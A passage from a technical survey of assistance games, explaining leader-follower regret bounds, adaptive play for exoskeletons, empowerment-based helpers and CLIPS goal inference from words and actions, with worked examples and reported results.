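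The greedy method works only if the players know in advance how often each meal will come up. For players who find out as they go, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapted a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*, by Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023). Their method applies to many problems in which each addition to a set adds less value than the one before, such as putting together a team.

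The method first lets a signal stand for a mixture of trays. Suppose each of the two signals has a half share of the sweet tray and a half share of the savoury one. To score this for cereal, the method adds up the shares of every tray that suits cereal, across both signals, and caps the total at 1. The sweet tray contributes a half from each signal, so the score is 1. These scores have no local maximum lower than the best score, and the method can improve the shares step by step as meals come up.

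The son can't bring half a tray, so the method then draws one tray for each signal at random, in proportion to the shares. The chance that neither signal gets the sweet tray is ½ × ½ = ¼, which leaves the mother a 75% chance of having a signal that works for cereal. With $k$ signals that each have a share of $1/k$, the chance is $1-(1-1/k)^k$, the same expression as for the greedy method. Whatever the shares, the draw preserves at least 63% of the score on average. (The pseudocode in the Berkeley paper draws a complete policy at once, which wouldn't secure this in general. The rounding technique it cites deals with the signals separately.)

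For any definite choice of trays, the score with shares equals the true score. Learning the best shares therefore gives a score with shares at least as high as that of the best convention, and the random draw keeps 63% of that score.

### A steady leader and a quick follower

So far a single planner has chosen both policies, but the players have to decide separately. In the Berkeley method, the leader runs the planner herself before each round, using the preferences so far to choose a pair of policies, and follows her half of the pair. The follower doesn't know which pair was chosen and has to learn its own half from the rewards.

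Write $\bar\pi_L^t$ and $\bar\pi_F^t$ for the planner's pair in round $t$. Adding and subtracting what that pair would have earned splits the regret in two:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \underbrace{\alpha\,\text{best} - \sum_t r(\bar\pi_L^t, \bar\pi_F^t; \theta_t)}_{\text{planner's loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_t r(\bar\pi_L^t, \bar\pi_F^t; \theta_t) - \sum_t r(\bar\pi_L^t, \pi_F^t; \theta_t)}_{\text{follower's loss}}$$

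The planner's loss is what the pair would lose if one agent controlled both players. The leader's policy is the same in both sums, so the follower's loss arises only when the follower's responses differ from the ones the planner intended.

Between changes of plan, the follower tries to match a fixed set of responses. Theorists measure performance on this problem by *tracking regret*, which compares a learner with a benchmark that changes a limited number of times. A good learner's tracking regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{TS}$ over $T$ rounds with $S$ different plans. The table applies this rate to 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

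| Plans the leader uses | Rounds per plan | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,162 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

If the leader adopts a slightly better convention every round, the follower has no time to learn any of them. She should therefore change conventions rarely, even if that means using a slightly worse one for a while, and the follower should adapt quickly when she does. If both adapt quickly, they may repeatedly fail to coordinate, as two copies of the simplest adaptive agent did in the study by Mu and colleagues.

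The difference in speed also decides who leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied an organisation that uses a predictive model and the people who adjust their behaviour to get a better result from it. If the organisation updates the model faster than people adjust, the people in effect become the Stackelberg leaders, the side that commits first, and the organisation responds to them. Theorists usually treat the organisation as the leader. In the Berkeley game, the partner who knows the goal leads for that reason, and she is also the slower one, so she leads in this second sense too.

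To keep her plans steady, the planner uses a learning method that only occasionally draws new shares. It also draws the random numbers for choosing trays once, at the start, and reuses them, so the same shares always lead to the same trays. Otherwise, her convention could change at random even when the planner had learned nothing new. With both features, the plan changes about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds, or about 100 times in 10,000 rounds.

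The follower runs a separate learner for each of the leader's actions. One learns which tray to bring for one tap, and another which to bring for two. Each gives more weight to trays that have earned points, but always returns a little weight to the others. Like the 10% chance of a switch in the breakfast example, this keeps every tray likely enough that the son can come back to it.

This follower needs to know only its own possible responses and the rewards they earn. It has no list of preferences the leader might have and never estimates which is the true one. Any other learner with equally low tracking regret would work as well, so the designer of an assistant has some choice of learner.

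### What an agreed code saves

Without any prior agreement, the planner loses about $\sqrt{T}$ points. The follower has to track about $\sqrt{T}$ plans, so it loses about

$$\sqrt{T \times \sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}.$$

This is the larger amount, and it sets the rate for the pair as a whole.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the partners agree on a code before the game, so the follower doesn't have to learn each new plan by trial and error. Whenever her plan changes, the leader plays a special sequence, then a second sequence that specifies the follower's new policy. The follower uses that policy until the next announcement. Each change takes a limited number of rounds, so the total loss falls to about $\sqrt{T}$.

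| Rounds | Loss without a code, $T^{3/4}$ | Loss with a code, $T^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 (32%) | 10 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 31,623 (3.2%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 (1%) | 10,000 (0.01%) |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the code cuts the total loss over 10,000 rounds from 1,000 points to 100. Without it, the pair would need 100 million rounds to bring the average loss down to the same 1%.

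The code specifies how the follower should respond from now on, but not the current preference, so after an announcement the mother still has to tap every day to show which meal she is making.

Announcements are also slow, because the follower has to be able to tell them from ordinary play. The special sequence is a random string that both partners know. Its length is twice the logarithm of $T$, with the number of signals as the base, so with two signals and 10,000 rounds it is 27 taps long. The partners draw the string after the preferences are settled, so the chance that it appears by accident in ordinary play is less than 1 in 10,000. Identifying the son's new policy from nine possibilities takes another four taps, so each announcement takes 31 rounds.

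A hundred announcements would then occupy 3,100 of the 10,000 rounds, and the pair might earn nothing in any of them. That is more than the 1,000 points a follower without the code would lose. By this rough count, the code reduces the total loss only after several million rounds. The proofs also guarantee nothing for a game of 10,000 rounds, because both limits exceed 40,000 points when the action counts and logarithms are restored and every hidden constant is 1, while the players can't lose more than 10,000. The rates are much more useful for predicting how the loss grows in long games than for estimating its size in short ones.

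The advantage of the code may also be smaller than the two rates suggest. In the formulas that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use, a leader who changes her plan only $S$ times loses about $\sqrt{T} + T/S$, and the follower loses about $\sqrt{TS}$. They set $S$ to about $\sqrt{T}$, which gives the $T^{3/4}$ rate. If the leader instead changes her plan about $T^{1/3}$ times, both $T/S$ and $\sqrt{TS}$ come to $T^{2/3}$, which is less than $T^{3/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 22 plans and a loss on the order of 460 points. The paper states only the $T^{3/4}$ rate, but its formulas seem to allow $T^{2/3}$ without any code.

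Whether a pair can reach $\sqrt{T}$ without prior agreement is an open question. The paper describes $\sqrt{T}$ as the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and supports this with a game in which the leader has only one action and so can't signal. Suppose the follower has to guess between two meals, one of which comes up 50.5% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the more common meal should come up about 5,050 times, but chance typically moves that number by about 50 either way. The follower therefore can't reliably tell which meal is more common, and always choosing the wrong one would lose it 100 points, which is $\sqrt{T}$.

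That argument measures the loss against the best pair's total. The Berkeley methods guarantee only 63% of that total, which is about 3,200 points in this game, and random guessing earns about 5,000. The example therefore doesn't rule out a faster rate when the loss is measured against 63% of the best total, as it is for the Berkeley methods.

### When preferences react to past play

The guarantees fail if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. The smallest case has three preferences and two signals. Suppose the mother wants cereal, soup or salad, and signals by tapping once or twice. The pair gains a point if the son serves the right meal.

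Cereal can have a better than even chance only if the son responds to some signal with cereal more than half the time. Each signal can favour only one meal that strongly, so at most two of the three meals can have a better than even chance. The opponent works out which meal is left over and makes the mother want it, so the pair succeeds with probability at most ½ in every round.

The best fixed pair does better in hindsight. The meal that came up least often accounts for at most a third of the rounds. A pair that gives up on that meal and uses one signal for each of the others is right at least two thirds of the time. The expected loss is therefore at least

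$$\tfrac{2}{3}T - \tfrac{1}{2}T = \tfrac{1}{6}T,$$

or 1,667 points in 10,000 rounds. Unlike the losses above, it doesn't become a smaller share of the total as the game goes on.

Acting at random doesn't solve the players' problem, because each has to randomise separately. If they shared a secret coin, they could choose together in each round which meal to give up, and every meal would have a two-thirds chance of being kept. With separate coins, the mother's choice would often clash with the son's.

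This result also uses the full benchmark. With three preferences, the proof rules out matching the best pair but not reaching 63% of its total, because two thirds of 10,000 is 6,667, 63% of that is about 4,210, and the players can earn 5,000 points by succeeding half the time. With five preferences and four signals, the proof rules out both, because the best pair earns at least 8,000 points, 63% of which is 5,057, and the players still can't expect more than 5,000.

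A leader that rarely changes its strategy is easier for a follower to keep up with, but its predictability is a further weakness against an opponent who reacts. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, consider a single learner with two options and an opponent who always penalises the option the learner used last. A learner that switches at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds takes the penalty in at least 9,899 of them. One of the two options is penalised in no more than half of the rounds, so the learner's regret relative to always choosing that option is about 4,900.

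A mother doesn't choose her dinner to make her son guess wrong, so real losses should usually be much smaller. But people's wishes depend on what has happened before. If he served soup yesterday, she may want something else today, and the guarantee no longer applies. The benchmark also becomes harder to interpret, because a different tray yesterday might have led to a different wish today.

### Short tasks and few actions

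Each task in this game ends after one action by each player. Unlike most of the followers described so far, this one can't use later actions within a task to gather more evidence before it responds or to correct a mistake. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed preference, and followers with private information, for future work.

A designer could treat a whole meal as a single action, but there would then be an enormous number of possible actions, and the limits on the loss grow with that number. The number of preferences affects only the computing time, not the limits. If each player has 20,000 actions, roughly as many as in the Minecraft game, the planner's part of the limit is about $4 \times 10^8 \sqrt{T}$, which falls below the total number of points available only after about $10^{17}$ rounds.

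### A leader who is still learning what she likes

The leader in the Berkeley game knows what every pair of actions would earn under every preference. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who has to find out what she likes by trying it. In each round, she suggests an option, a robot chooses either that option or another, and she experiences the result. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards. Each option's average reward stays the same throughout, unlike the preferences in the Berkeley game.

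If she already knows what she likes and suggests the best option more often than any other, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long they continue. The same robot can cause lasting harm if she is still learning. Suppose she knows coffee well, but her first cup of tea is bad. She asks for coffee and the robot keeps making it, so she never discovers that she would usually prefer tea. Chan and colleagues proved that a pair like this can keep losing reward in every round forever.

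A robot that accounts for her learning can avoid this by occasionally making each drink regardless of what she asks for, and doing so less often over time. If she most often asks for the drink that has been best so far, the average loss then shrinks to zero.

Their results also show that a follower doesn't always need a steady leader. Suppose each drink is either good or bad, and she repeats her request after a good one and asks for something else after a bad one. On her own, she would never settle on the best drink. But a robot that knows her rule can infer from each request whether the last drink was good, so it can learn as well as if it had tasted the drinks itself. The pair does as well as possible even though she constantly changes her mind. The follower in the Berkeley game needs a steady leader because it has to find out by trial and error what her actions mean.

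In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the 2019 study's first author wrote that assistance games had proved too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. A companion post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, adds that the study's setting may have been too simple to be interesting, and that an application with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. AssistanceZero had already shown in 2025 that an assistance game can work in a fairly complicated setting. But the Berkeley paper, which contains only proofs, is open to the same criticism as the 2019 study.

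### A leader who follows instructions

The least realistic requirement is that the leader runs a particular learning algorithm. She has to remember every past preference, recalculate the planner's choice in each round and keep to her half of the plan even when the follower isn't yet doing its part. Suppose the plan has just changed so that two taps now mean the savoury tray, but the son still brings the sweet one. A real mother who wanted soup might go back to the old signal because it would get her the right tray today, whereas the algorithm requires her to keep tapping twice until he learns.

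A machine could run this algorithm more easily than a person could, so the full guarantee suits two programs better than a person and a program. With a human leader, only the follower's side of the argument applies. If she changes her habits rarely and doesn't base them on what the follower does, a follower with low tracking regret will earn nearly as much as the best responses to those habits would. The size of that payoff depends on her habits. If she taps once for every meal, the son can do no better than bring the tray that suits the most meals.

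## Adaptive play: helping without working out the goal

The follower in the Berkeley game never estimated its partner's preference, but it saw the reward after every round, which let Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put a limit on its regret. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) removed the reward too, so their follower sees only its partner's actions, and it doesn't try to infer her goal. They proved that it still reaches the best shared outcome, provided that she can approach her goal gradually and keeps adjusting to what the follower does. The result therefore suits gradual adjustments, such as finding a comfortable way of walking, much better than discrete choices, such as the one between breakfast and soup.

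Their main example is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to make walking easier. The wearer adapts her steps to use as little energy as possible. The exoskeleton registers her movements but can't measure that energy, which normally requires analysing her breath. The energy is the pair's shared *cost*, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so both try to keep it low.

### Copying the leader's end of a shelf

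The basic idea is easiest to see in an illustration that is simpler than the actual method. A leader and a follower are putting up a shelf, each holding one end. She holds hers at height $h$, the follower holds its end at height $m$, and she wants the shelf level at height $g$. Their shared cost is

$$(h-g)^2 + (h-m)^2 .$$

Suppose $g = 8$ and the follower starts at 0. If she raised her end straight to 8, the shelf would tilt badly, so she does best to stop halfway, at 4. The follower copies her and moves to 4. She then moves to 6, the follower copies her, and she moves to 7. Both ends keep getting closer to 8, although the follower never estimates $g$.

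Copying works here because her best height depends on where the follower is. Now suppose they are putting up a ramp, and the follower's end should be twice as high as hers:

$$(h-g)^2 + (m-2g)^2 .$$

She now holds her end at 8 wherever the follower is. The follower copies her and stays at 8, although its end should be at 16. The cost stays at 64, and the follower cannot tell from her actions that it is in the wrong place.

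### Committing to a response

Isa and colleagues get around this by having the follower commit to a rule for responding to whatever the leader does next. Isa's March 2026 poster, also titled *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, sets out the method in rounds called epochs. In epoch $k$:

1. The follower starts from the pair of actions that ended the previous epoch, $h_{k-1}$ and $m_{k-1}$.
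2. It draws a matrix $L_k$ from a fixed list. The matrix determines which of the follower's movements respond to which of the leader's.
3. It commits to the rule

$$m = m_{k-1} + \nu_k L_k\,(h - h_{k-1}),$$

   where the *gain* $\nu_k$ sets how strongly it responds.

4. The leader acts for $T$ steps and lowers the cost as far as she can under that rule, using any learning method.
5. The pair of actions they end on becomes the starting point for the next epoch.

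When each player controls a single number, $L_k$ is also a single number. The table shows the method applied to the ramp, with a gain of 1 and $L_k$ set to +1 and then −1.

| Epoch | Follower's rule | Leader's best height | Follower's height | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| 1 | $m = h$ | 12 | 12 | 32 |
| 2 | $m = 24 - h$ | 8 | 16 | 0 |

In the first epoch, the follower's end rises with the leader's. She wants her own end at 8 and the follower's at 16, so she settles on 12. In the second epoch, the follower's end rises when hers falls, so she lowers hers to 8, which puts the follower's at 16. Because the follower's rules let her move both ends, she now has a reason to correct the follower's end too.

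The pair needs only two epochs because this cost function is equally steep in every direction and the follower tries two directions at right angles. The pair would need more epochs for most other cost functions.

The learner in Kleine Büning and colleagues' maze game also commits first, but it infers the goal. It keeps track of all the reward functions that fit its partner's responses so far, picks one partly at random, and commits to the best policy for that function. If that policy is poor, the partner's next response may rule out the guess. Isa's follower, by contrast, remembers only the last pair of actions.

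### What the cost has to look like

The leader can repeat her last action under each new rule, and the follower will then repeat its own, so if she always finds the best response, the cost never rises from one epoch to the next. Proving that it reaches the minimum requires some assumptions about the cost.

One assumption is that the cost has a *Lipschitz gradient*, meaning its slope can't change faster than a fixed rate. This excludes cliffs and sharp corners, where a small adjustment could have a very large effect.

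The other is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. Write $z$ for the pair of actions $(h, m)$, $f(z)$ for its cost and $f^*$ for the lowest possible cost. The condition requires a positive constant $\mu$ such that, for every $z$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla f(z)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(f(z) - f^*\big).$$

Here $\|\nabla f(z)\|$ is the steepness of the cost at $z$. The further the cost is above its minimum, the steeper it has to be, so it can be flat only at the minimum. Someone who keeps going downhill can't get stuck on a ledge or in a shallow dip.

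The cost doesn't have to be bowl-shaped. For example, $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$ has ripples but is flat only at its lowest point, $x = 0$. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same condition to prove that step-by-step improvement finds the best solution to a control problem whose costs aren't bowl-shaped.

Both assumptions allow the ramp. The square of its slope is four times its cost everywhere, so the condition holds with $\mu = 2$. At the point where the copying follower stops, the cost is 64 and the slope is 16, so the cost could still fall, but copying doesn't let the leader lower it.

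Isa lists a third assumption, *subspace alignment*, and the ramp shows why something like it is necessary. If the follower used only the rule that makes both ends rise together, the pair would stay at 12 and 12 forever, because moving both ends the same way from there no longer lowers the cost, although lowering one and raising the other would. So the follower needs a varied enough list of rules and has to keep trying different ones.

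The assumptions exclude many of the goals in the games described so far. A recipe is either the one she wants or a different one, so she can't get from a smoothie to a parfait through a series of small improvements. The assumptions also exclude cost functions with a second, slightly worse solution. If a wearer can walk comfortably with either short, quick steps or long, slow ones, the pair could settle on the one that takes a little more energy. Researchers would have to measure the energy used in walking to find out whether it meets the condition.

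When the assumptions hold, the expected cost after $k$ epochs satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(z_k)] - f^* \;\le\; \rho^k\,\big(f(z_0) - f^*\big) + \varepsilon_\infty ,$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The limit on the excess cost therefore shrinks by the same factor in every epoch. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten epochs bring it down to about a thousandth of the starting excess.

The last term, $\varepsilon_\infty$, is a *noise floor*. It is zero if the leader's learning involves no randomness. Otherwise, the pair may never get closer to the minimum than the floor. A high gain amplifies her random variation and raises the floor, while a low gain slows progress. Longer epochs give her more time to find a good response, but they can also add noise.

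This method depends mostly on the leader, who has to sense the cost and lower it under each new rule, though she doesn't need to know what the rule is. If she keeps to her old habits whatever the follower does, the follower can't learn anything from her.

### Keeping a circle small

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested an earlier version of the method on 140 people recruited online. Each participant moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's radius was the shared cost, which depended on both the mouse position and the follower's action. The follower received the mouse position but not the size of the circle.

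In the simplest version, each player controlled one number, and each round had two ten-second trials. In one trial, the follower stayed still and took the participant's average position over the last five seconds as its estimate of her best action. In the other, the follower matched her movements one for one, and its own average position became its new starting point. This follower estimates the best pair of actions, but not the cost function. On the ramp, the same procedure would move the follower's end through 12, 14 and 15 towards 16.

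In the other versions, one or both players controlled two numbers, so the follower had to try more rules per round. Every version had ten rounds.

| Numbers controlled (person / follower) | Participants | Trials per round | Seconds per trial | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 80 | 2 | 10 | 3 min 20 s |
| 1 / 2 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 5 min |
| 2 / 1 | 20 | 3 | 25 | 12 min 30 s |
| 2 / 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 min 50 s |

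In the simplest version, the researchers started the follower from eight points, each 0.65 away from the best pair of actions, with ten participants per point. Each action ranged from −1 to 1. The median estimate moved quickly to the best pair from every starting point, and the other versions converged too. The results closely matched a simulation in which the leader always responds perfectly. In the simulation of the simplest version, the follower's error halves in every round after the first.

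The researchers chose a cost like that of the ramp, where the best mouse position doesn't depend on where the follower is. A stationary follower therefore couldn't have learned where to go from people's reactions to it, so the experiment tested the part of the method that copying lacks.

The test was also easy in other ways. Participants could always see the cost on the screen, while someone wearing an exoskeleton has only a vague and delayed sense of how much energy she is using. The researchers also removed anyone who failed five times to find the best position in a practice trial. They describe the artificial cost as a key limitation and propose comparing their method with existing exoskeleton tuning methods that measure energy.

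The 2026 work reports a human experiment of the same size as the simplest version, with ten people at each starting point. It adds a test on the *cart-pole*, a standard control problem in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. Two agents balanced the pole together, with a reinforcement learning program as the leader. Isa and colleagues report that the pair converged consistently, so the method can also work when the leader is a machine that is still learning.

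### When the best point moves

The 2025 experiments kept the cost fixed, and the theorem assumes it is fixed, so neither directly shows how the follower responds when the goal changes. But the theorem holds from any starting point. If the goal changes and then stays fixed, the old pair of actions becomes a new starting point, and the excess cost starts to shrink again.

If the pair has settled on the ramp at 8 and 16 and the leader then decides that she wants $g = 4$, the 2025 procedure moves the follower's end from 16 to 10, then 9, then 8.5, approaching 8. It would do the same after a hundred rounds at the old heights. By contrast, the fixed-goal follower in the breakfast example took longer to recover the longer it had been right about the old goal.

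The follower doesn't have to notice when the goal changes either, as long as it keeps trying new rules. If the leader responds perfectly, this loses nothing while the goal stays the same, because once the pair has reached the best point, her best response to any new rule is to stay there. If the leader makes mistakes, though, each new rule could disturb a good arrangement.

The goal has to stay the same for a while. If the error halves every round, a follower that is 10 units off needs four rounds to get within 1 unit. At 20 seconds a round, that takes 80 seconds, so if the leader changes her mind every minute, the follower will always be behind. If she returns to an earlier goal, the follower has to find its way there again, because it keeps no record of where it has been.

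### Learning a partner's habits

A follower with a longer memory could learn regular patterns in how its partner changes. Stanford HAI's *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020) describes one such method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). From earlier interactions, the robot learns a simple summary of what its partner is trying to do, called a *latent strategy*, rather than trying to predict every possible move. It also learns how its own behaviour will affect her strategy the next time.

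The researchers tested the method with two robots playing air hockey. The shooter aimed away from the spot where the goalie had last blocked a shot. The goalie learned this and used its blocks to make the shooter aim where the goalie could block best. It eventually stopped more than 90% of the shots. It did less well against a human shooter. Dorsa Sadigh, one of the researchers, attributed this to human movements being complex and imperfect.

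LILI can prepare for a change before it happens, while Isa's follower can only adjust afterwards. But the goalie robot knew its own objective, to stop the puck, and only the shooter's way of choosing where to aim was hidden. A robot helping someone with a hidden goal would still need some way to tell good help from bad, such as a reward, which Isa's follower does not use.

Stanford HAI reports that LILI works with partners as well as opponents. The goalie succeeded because it got the shooter to aim where the goalie preferred. An assistant that learns to influence its user in this way might lead her into habits that are easy to help with but not what she wanted.

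### Giving the leader more influence

A follower can also help without knowing the goal by making many different outcomes easier for the leader to reach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains a follower to increase the leader's *empowerment*, roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. The coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer relies on the same idea.

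Training repeats three steps. The leader and follower act together, a network learns from the record which later states tend to follow from which actions, and reinforcement learning then improves the follower's policy. For a later state $s^+$, the follower's reward is

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^F, a^L) - \phi'(s, a^F)\big)^{\top} \psi(s^+).$$

The network learns $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$, which are lists of numbers that summarise actions and states. If it has learned them well, the reward is approximately

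$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^F, a^L)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^F)} .$$

The reward compares how likely the later state is given the leader's action with how likely it is when her action is unknown. If her action makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero.

Suppose the leader stands in a corridor with four doors and is equally likely to try any of them. If they are all locked, she stays in the corridor whichever door she tries, and the follower's reward is zero. If they are all open, each door leads to a different room, and the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. So the follower has a reason to unlock doors even though it doesn't know which room she wants, and its help is still useful if she changes her mind.

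But the reward is also log 4 when only three doors are open, because her four choices then lead to three rooms and the corridor, which are still four different outcomes. Empowerment measures how much her actions affect the outcome, regardless of which outcome she wants, so the follower gains nothing by opening the last door, even if that is the only one she cares about.

### What a follower gives up without a belief

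The best reason for a follower not to form a belief about the goal is that the belief may rest on a false assumption that the follower can't detect. Suppose a follower on the ramp knows its end should be twice as high as the leader's. It sees her hold her end at 8, infers that $g = 8$, and goes straight to 16. Now suppose it wrongly assumes its end should be three times as high. It goes to 24 and stays there. She keeps her end at 8, as it expects, so no later observation reveals the mistake. Isa's follower needs no such assumption, because the leader herself corrects its position. It could also help with a goal that she can't put into words, as long as she can feel when things are getting better.

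The main argument against this approach is that the follower can find good help only by trying out responses on the leader. A follower with a belief about the goal can predict that a step is likely to do harm and hold back until it has more evidence. AssistanceZero could also predict the reward for an action before taking it. Isa's follower can't make such predictions, so she may have to put up with a poor rule before it finds a better one. Twenty seconds of slightly awkward walking does her little harm, and she can go back to her old stride at any time. But a kitchen assistant that wrongly adds tomato to the yogurt can't undo the mistake.

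Having no belief about the goal also limits what the follower can carry from one situation to the next. After it has found the best settings for flat pavement, it still has to learn the best ones for stairs by trial and error, even though the wearer wants the same thing in both places. If she told it that she was about to climb the stairs, its rule would give it no way to use that warning.

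## CLIPS: adding instructions to observed actions

A follower that keeps a belief about the goal can treat a sentence, such as a warning about the stairs, as evidence, just as it treats an action. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces a follower of this kind, called CLIPS. It inferred the leader's goal better from her words and actions together than from either alone. But the leader always had a complete goal in mind, whereas records of people working with language models show that many of their requirements take shape only during the work.

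### Which red key?

The main test is a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The leader wants one of four gems, which often lie behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of its own colour. The follower can fetch keys and unlock doors. One puzzle has three red keys. The leader walks part of the way and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" Her request alone doesn't specify which one. CLIPS also uses the path she has walked to infer that she wants the yellow gem, and picks up the red key that suits that goal.

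CLIPS assumes that the leader plans for both partners, so it can do without the levels of reasoning in the block game. She works out a joint plan, carries out her own part and sometimes mentions part of the rest. The model of how she speaks has four steps:

1. At each moment, she decides whether to say anything.
2. If she does, she looks ahead along the plan and picks out the important actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door.
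3. She selects a few of these to form a command.
4. She puts the command into ordinary words.

A language model handles the last step. Given a possible command $c$, it supplies the probability that she would express it with the sentence $u_t$ that the follower heard. The follower then works backwards. For each goal $\theta$ and joint plan $\pi$, it updates its belief by

$$b_t(\theta,\pi) \;\propto\; b_{t-1}(\theta,\pi)\;\underbrace{P(a^L_t \mid s_t,\pi)}_{\text{her action}}\;\underbrace{\sum_c P(u_t \mid c)\,P(c \mid s_t,\pi)}_{\text{her words}} .$$

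The follower leaves its own actions out of this update, although the joint plan includes them. Otherwise, a follower that had been standing still might infer from its own idleness that the leader wanted something she could get without help.

It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost,

$$a^F_t = \arg\min_{a^F} \sum_{\theta,\pi} b_t(\theta,\pi)\; C_\pi(s_t, a^L_t, a^F),$$

where $C_\pi$ is the cost of reaching the goal if the follower takes that action now and the pair follows the plan from then on.

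### A diamond and a pearl

A smaller puzzle shows why the follower has to judge words and actions together. To reach a diamond, the leader must open one red door and one blue door. To reach a pearl, she must open either two red doors or two blue ones, and then a yellow door. Each key works once. She picks up the first key herself and asks the follower for the next one she needs, but one time in ten she names the wrong colour. Her goal is equally likely to be either gem, and her first key is equally likely to be red or blue.

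| What the follower observes | Probability if she wants the diamond | Probability if she wants the pearl | Belief in the pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| she picks up a red key | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| she asks for a red key | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The action fits both gems equally well, and so does the sentence. Together they suggest the pearl, because a leader who wanted the diamond would normally have asked for a blue key to go with her red one. A follower that weighed the action and the sentence separately and then combined the results would still give each gem a 50% chance. CLIPS can do better because it judges the sentence against the steps left in the plan once she has a red key.

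She will also need a yellow key for the pearl, though she hasn't mentioned it. Suppose that fetching it along with the red one takes the follower 6 extra steps, while a separate trip later would take 10. If the follower assigns probability $b$ to the pearl being her goal, fetching the yellow key now saves $10b - 6$ steps on average, which is a loss of one step at $b = 0.5$ and a gain of three at $b = 0.9$. A follower that takes her instruction literally brings only the red key.

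Similarly, in one of the real puzzles, the leader asked for a single red key when she needed two to reach her gem, and CLIPS picked up both. In another, she asked the follower to unlock a red door without saying which of two she meant, and CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want. In a household task, she put three plates on the table and asked for the forks and knives, so the follower had to infer that she needed three of each.

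### Words, actions or both

The researchers wrote 30 puzzles and 25 household problems, such as setting a table or preparing ingredients. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence, with literal instruction followers, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that could take images as input. The last two columns cover the household problems.

| Follower | Probability given to the true gem | Length of the joint plan | Agreement with people on how to help | Probability given to the true household goal | Length of the joint plan |
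|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (words and actions) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 1.55 | 0.47 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | 0.11 | – | – |

Plan lengths are relative to those of CLIPS, and agreement is the correlation with people's average judgement. With four gems, random guessing would give the true gem a probability of 0.25, so actions alone gave little information about the goal by the time the leader spoke. GPT-4V did hardly better than chance, but it had only one picture of each puzzle and no worked examples, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

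A hundred people each judged 15 of the puzzles. On average they gave the true gem a probability of 0.67, slightly less than CLIPS did. CLIPS's inferences about the goal were closer to their average judgement than most individuals' answers were, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.85 for the typical participant.

The tests suited CLIPS in two ways. The simulated leader followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and the researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous and incomplete instructions. The results show how much context helps when an instruction is unclear, but not how often people give unclear instructions. CLIPS also checks every possible goal in turn, which would take too long with many goals. Its model does not allow for the leader changing her goal, and in these tests it stopped updating its belief after her last instruction.

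Combining words and actions also helped the cooking robot BALI when it had no list of recipes and couldn't ask questions. In that setting, Ghose and colleagues found that BALI made 4.9 mistakes per meal, compared with 11.8 for a method using only actions and 13.4 for one that inferred the goal only from dialogue.

### Leaving the inference to a language model

CLIPS uses a language model only to judge how likely a sentence is, and does the rest with ordinary planning and probability. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, used language models for the whole task. They adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 puzzles, eight with clear instructions and twelve with incomplete or ambiguous ones. Each model received either two example puzzles or seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and some extra rules. Fifty-two students received the same two example puzzles.

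| | Gem identified, two examples | Gem identified, seven examples | Plan correct, two examples | Plan correct, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – | 71% | – |

All three models did worse than the students when given the same information. The two larger models matched people when also given the seven worked examples, but the difference between 85% and 80% is a single puzzle. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the study doesn't show how current ones would do.

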